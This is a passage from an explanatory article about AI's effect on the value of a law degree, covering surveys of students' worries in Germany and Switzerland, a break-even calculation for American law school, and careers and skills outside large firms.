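| AI replacing them later | 36.8% |

Participation was voluntary, and the sample isn't representative of German law students. People who use an app to prepare for examinations may be more anxious about them, and Jurafuchs sells help with that problem. The order of the worries is probably more reliable than the percentages. The worry about finding a suitable job may include some fear of AI, because a student who expects large firms to hire fewer people could have ticked either answer or both.

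The same survey found that 58.8% had considered dropping out or changing subject because of the psychological strain. Effer-Uhe cites a 2022 survey in which only a third of graduates would recommend studying law and 44% would not. Many law students were already unhappy with their studies before AI became a serious competitor for their work.

Surveys of other groups give similar figures. In Switzerland, 41% of people under 25 have great or very great worries, according to Bilanz, which interprets this as a sign that a large share of young people fear for their jobs because of AI. In the Bloomberg Law survey, Colliander reports, 36% of younger associates were worried, about the same share as among the German students, compared with about one in four of all the lawyers surveyed. It is mildly surprising that associates, who see AI at work every day, are no more worried than students who have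 not yet started work. But the surveys asked different questions in different countries, so the match may be a coincidence.

The Swiss news site watson visited a graduate fair in Zurich in October and found that starting a career had become harder (Wecker and Hubacher, 2026, *«Würde den reinen Studiumsweg nicht mehr gehen»*). The student quoted in the headline would no longer take a purely academic route. The attendees came from many subjects, and people at such a fair are mostly still looking for a job, so they are likely to be gloomier than graduates who already have one.

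Fear of AI can also affect the job market by changing which careers students choose. Some young Swiss in vocational training are already looking for occupations that are harder to automate, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss youth in vocational training seek jobs less prone to automation*. If school leavers avoid law for the same reason, those who choose it anyway will have fewer competitors in 2032.

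### Cost, and what the alternative is

For a Swiss or German school leaver, the alternative to a law degree is often a degree in another subject. Tuition at public universities, living costs and lost wages are about the same for both. A student worried about AI therefore has to ask whether it will hurt lawyers more than it hurts graduates in the other subject. The jobs.ch analysis gives no reason to switch from law to business studies, because it found entry-level jobs under particular pressure in business, IT, marketing and finance. Nursing or a skilled trade looks safer in the same data, but few people choose between law and nursing based on job advertisements alone.

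The calculation is different for Americans, who pay for three more years of study after they already have a degree. In purely financial terms, law school is worthwhile if

chance of getting a lawyer's job > extra cost of law school ÷ extra lifetime earnings as a lawyer

In an invented example, tuition costs $150,000 and three years without a salary cost another $150,000. As a lawyer, the graduate would earn $25,000 a year more than otherwise, or $750,000 over 30 years. Law school pays off if the chance of getting a job as a lawyer is above 40%. If AI reduced the difference in pay to $12,000 a year, that threshold would rise to 83%. Even the class of 2025, with 84.6% of its graduates in such jobs, would be only just above it. Interest on student loans would raise both thresholds.

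An American applicant should therefore consider what lawyers' jobs are likely to pay as well as how many graduates get them. Scholarships matter a lot, because free tuition lowers the threshold in the gloomier case from 83% to about 42%.

### Careers outside law firms

Much of the debate about AI and young lawyers concerns large commercial firms, where only a minority of law graduates work. In *Ich werde Jurist. Was bedeutet das heute in der Schweiz eigentlich?*, Ziegler describes Swiss law graduates' careers as more varied than ever, from lawyer and general counsel to compliance officer and head of a government office. The routes into these careers differ, and Ziegler warns of problems with how degrees are recognised and combined. Students who want the option of taking the bar examination need to check that their programme leads to it.

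The most measurable growth is in German companies. The number of lawyers with only an ordinary licence fell by 295 in 2025 to 138,420, continuing a decline that began in 2017. The total number of lawyers still rose, mainly because more people held a licence as a *Syndikusrechtsanwalt*, a lawyer employed by a company or association. On BRAK's figures, the number of lawyers outside the ordinary-only category grew by nearly 5% in a year, from about 27,800 to 29,100. Some of them may have changed their licence without changing their job.

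| Career | In its favour | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Courts and prosecution in Germany | Many retirements by 2030; states struggle to recruit | Pay is falling further behind law firms, and this year's beginners arrive after 2030 |
| Company legal departments | Growing number of in-house lawyers in Germany | They often want experience, and Anthropic built its first legal plugin for them |
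| Public administration in Switzerland | Open to law graduates who haven't passed the bar examination | Administrative work is among the most affected by AI |

None of these is safe from AI, but a court or public authority doesn't earn money from beginners' billed hours, so it may react more slowly than a law firm. Its budget also depends on politicians, as American graduates found out in 2025.

### Skills that keep their value under either forecast

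People who train or employ young lawyers largely agree that lawyers will still need skills of their own. Thomas Fischer is a partner at the German firm Arnecke Sibeth Dabelstein, which uses Harvey every day. In JURios' *So setzen deutsche Wirtschaftskanzleien KI wirklich ein* (2026), he expects AI to take over the paperwork and names independent thinking as the most important skill. Bauermeister and colleagues worry that AI could endanger the ability to read complex texts, to think while writing, and to question a solution, whether it came from a person or a machine. Kalaidos FH, a Swiss university of applied sciences that teaches law, calls AI useful but says it doesn't make anyone a lawyer.

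These are opinions, and a law school has an obvious reason to hold them. The tests of current models better support the value of two narrower skills, questioning clients well and spotting what a document lacks. Models rarely identified when a client had left out a decisive fact, and even the best ones usually missed something in a long report. Both skills are useful under either forecast. If firms hire fewer beginners, they will want those who can check AI's work, and if cheaper services bring in new clients, someone will have to find out what those clients need.

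But students who start this year will enter the job market in 2032, and the models' weaknesses may not last that long. Models improved noticeably on Harvey's long tasks between May and November 2026. A student who picks a specialism only because AI is bad at it now runs the risk that developers will fix the problem within six years.

Admission to the bar offers a different kind of protection, because lawyers keep the right to represent clients in court even as models improve. But that right doesn't determine how many lawyers a firm needs for the work. Swiss students can wait until they have a degree to decide whether to seek admission. By then, they will at least know whether firms and courts still offer enough internships.
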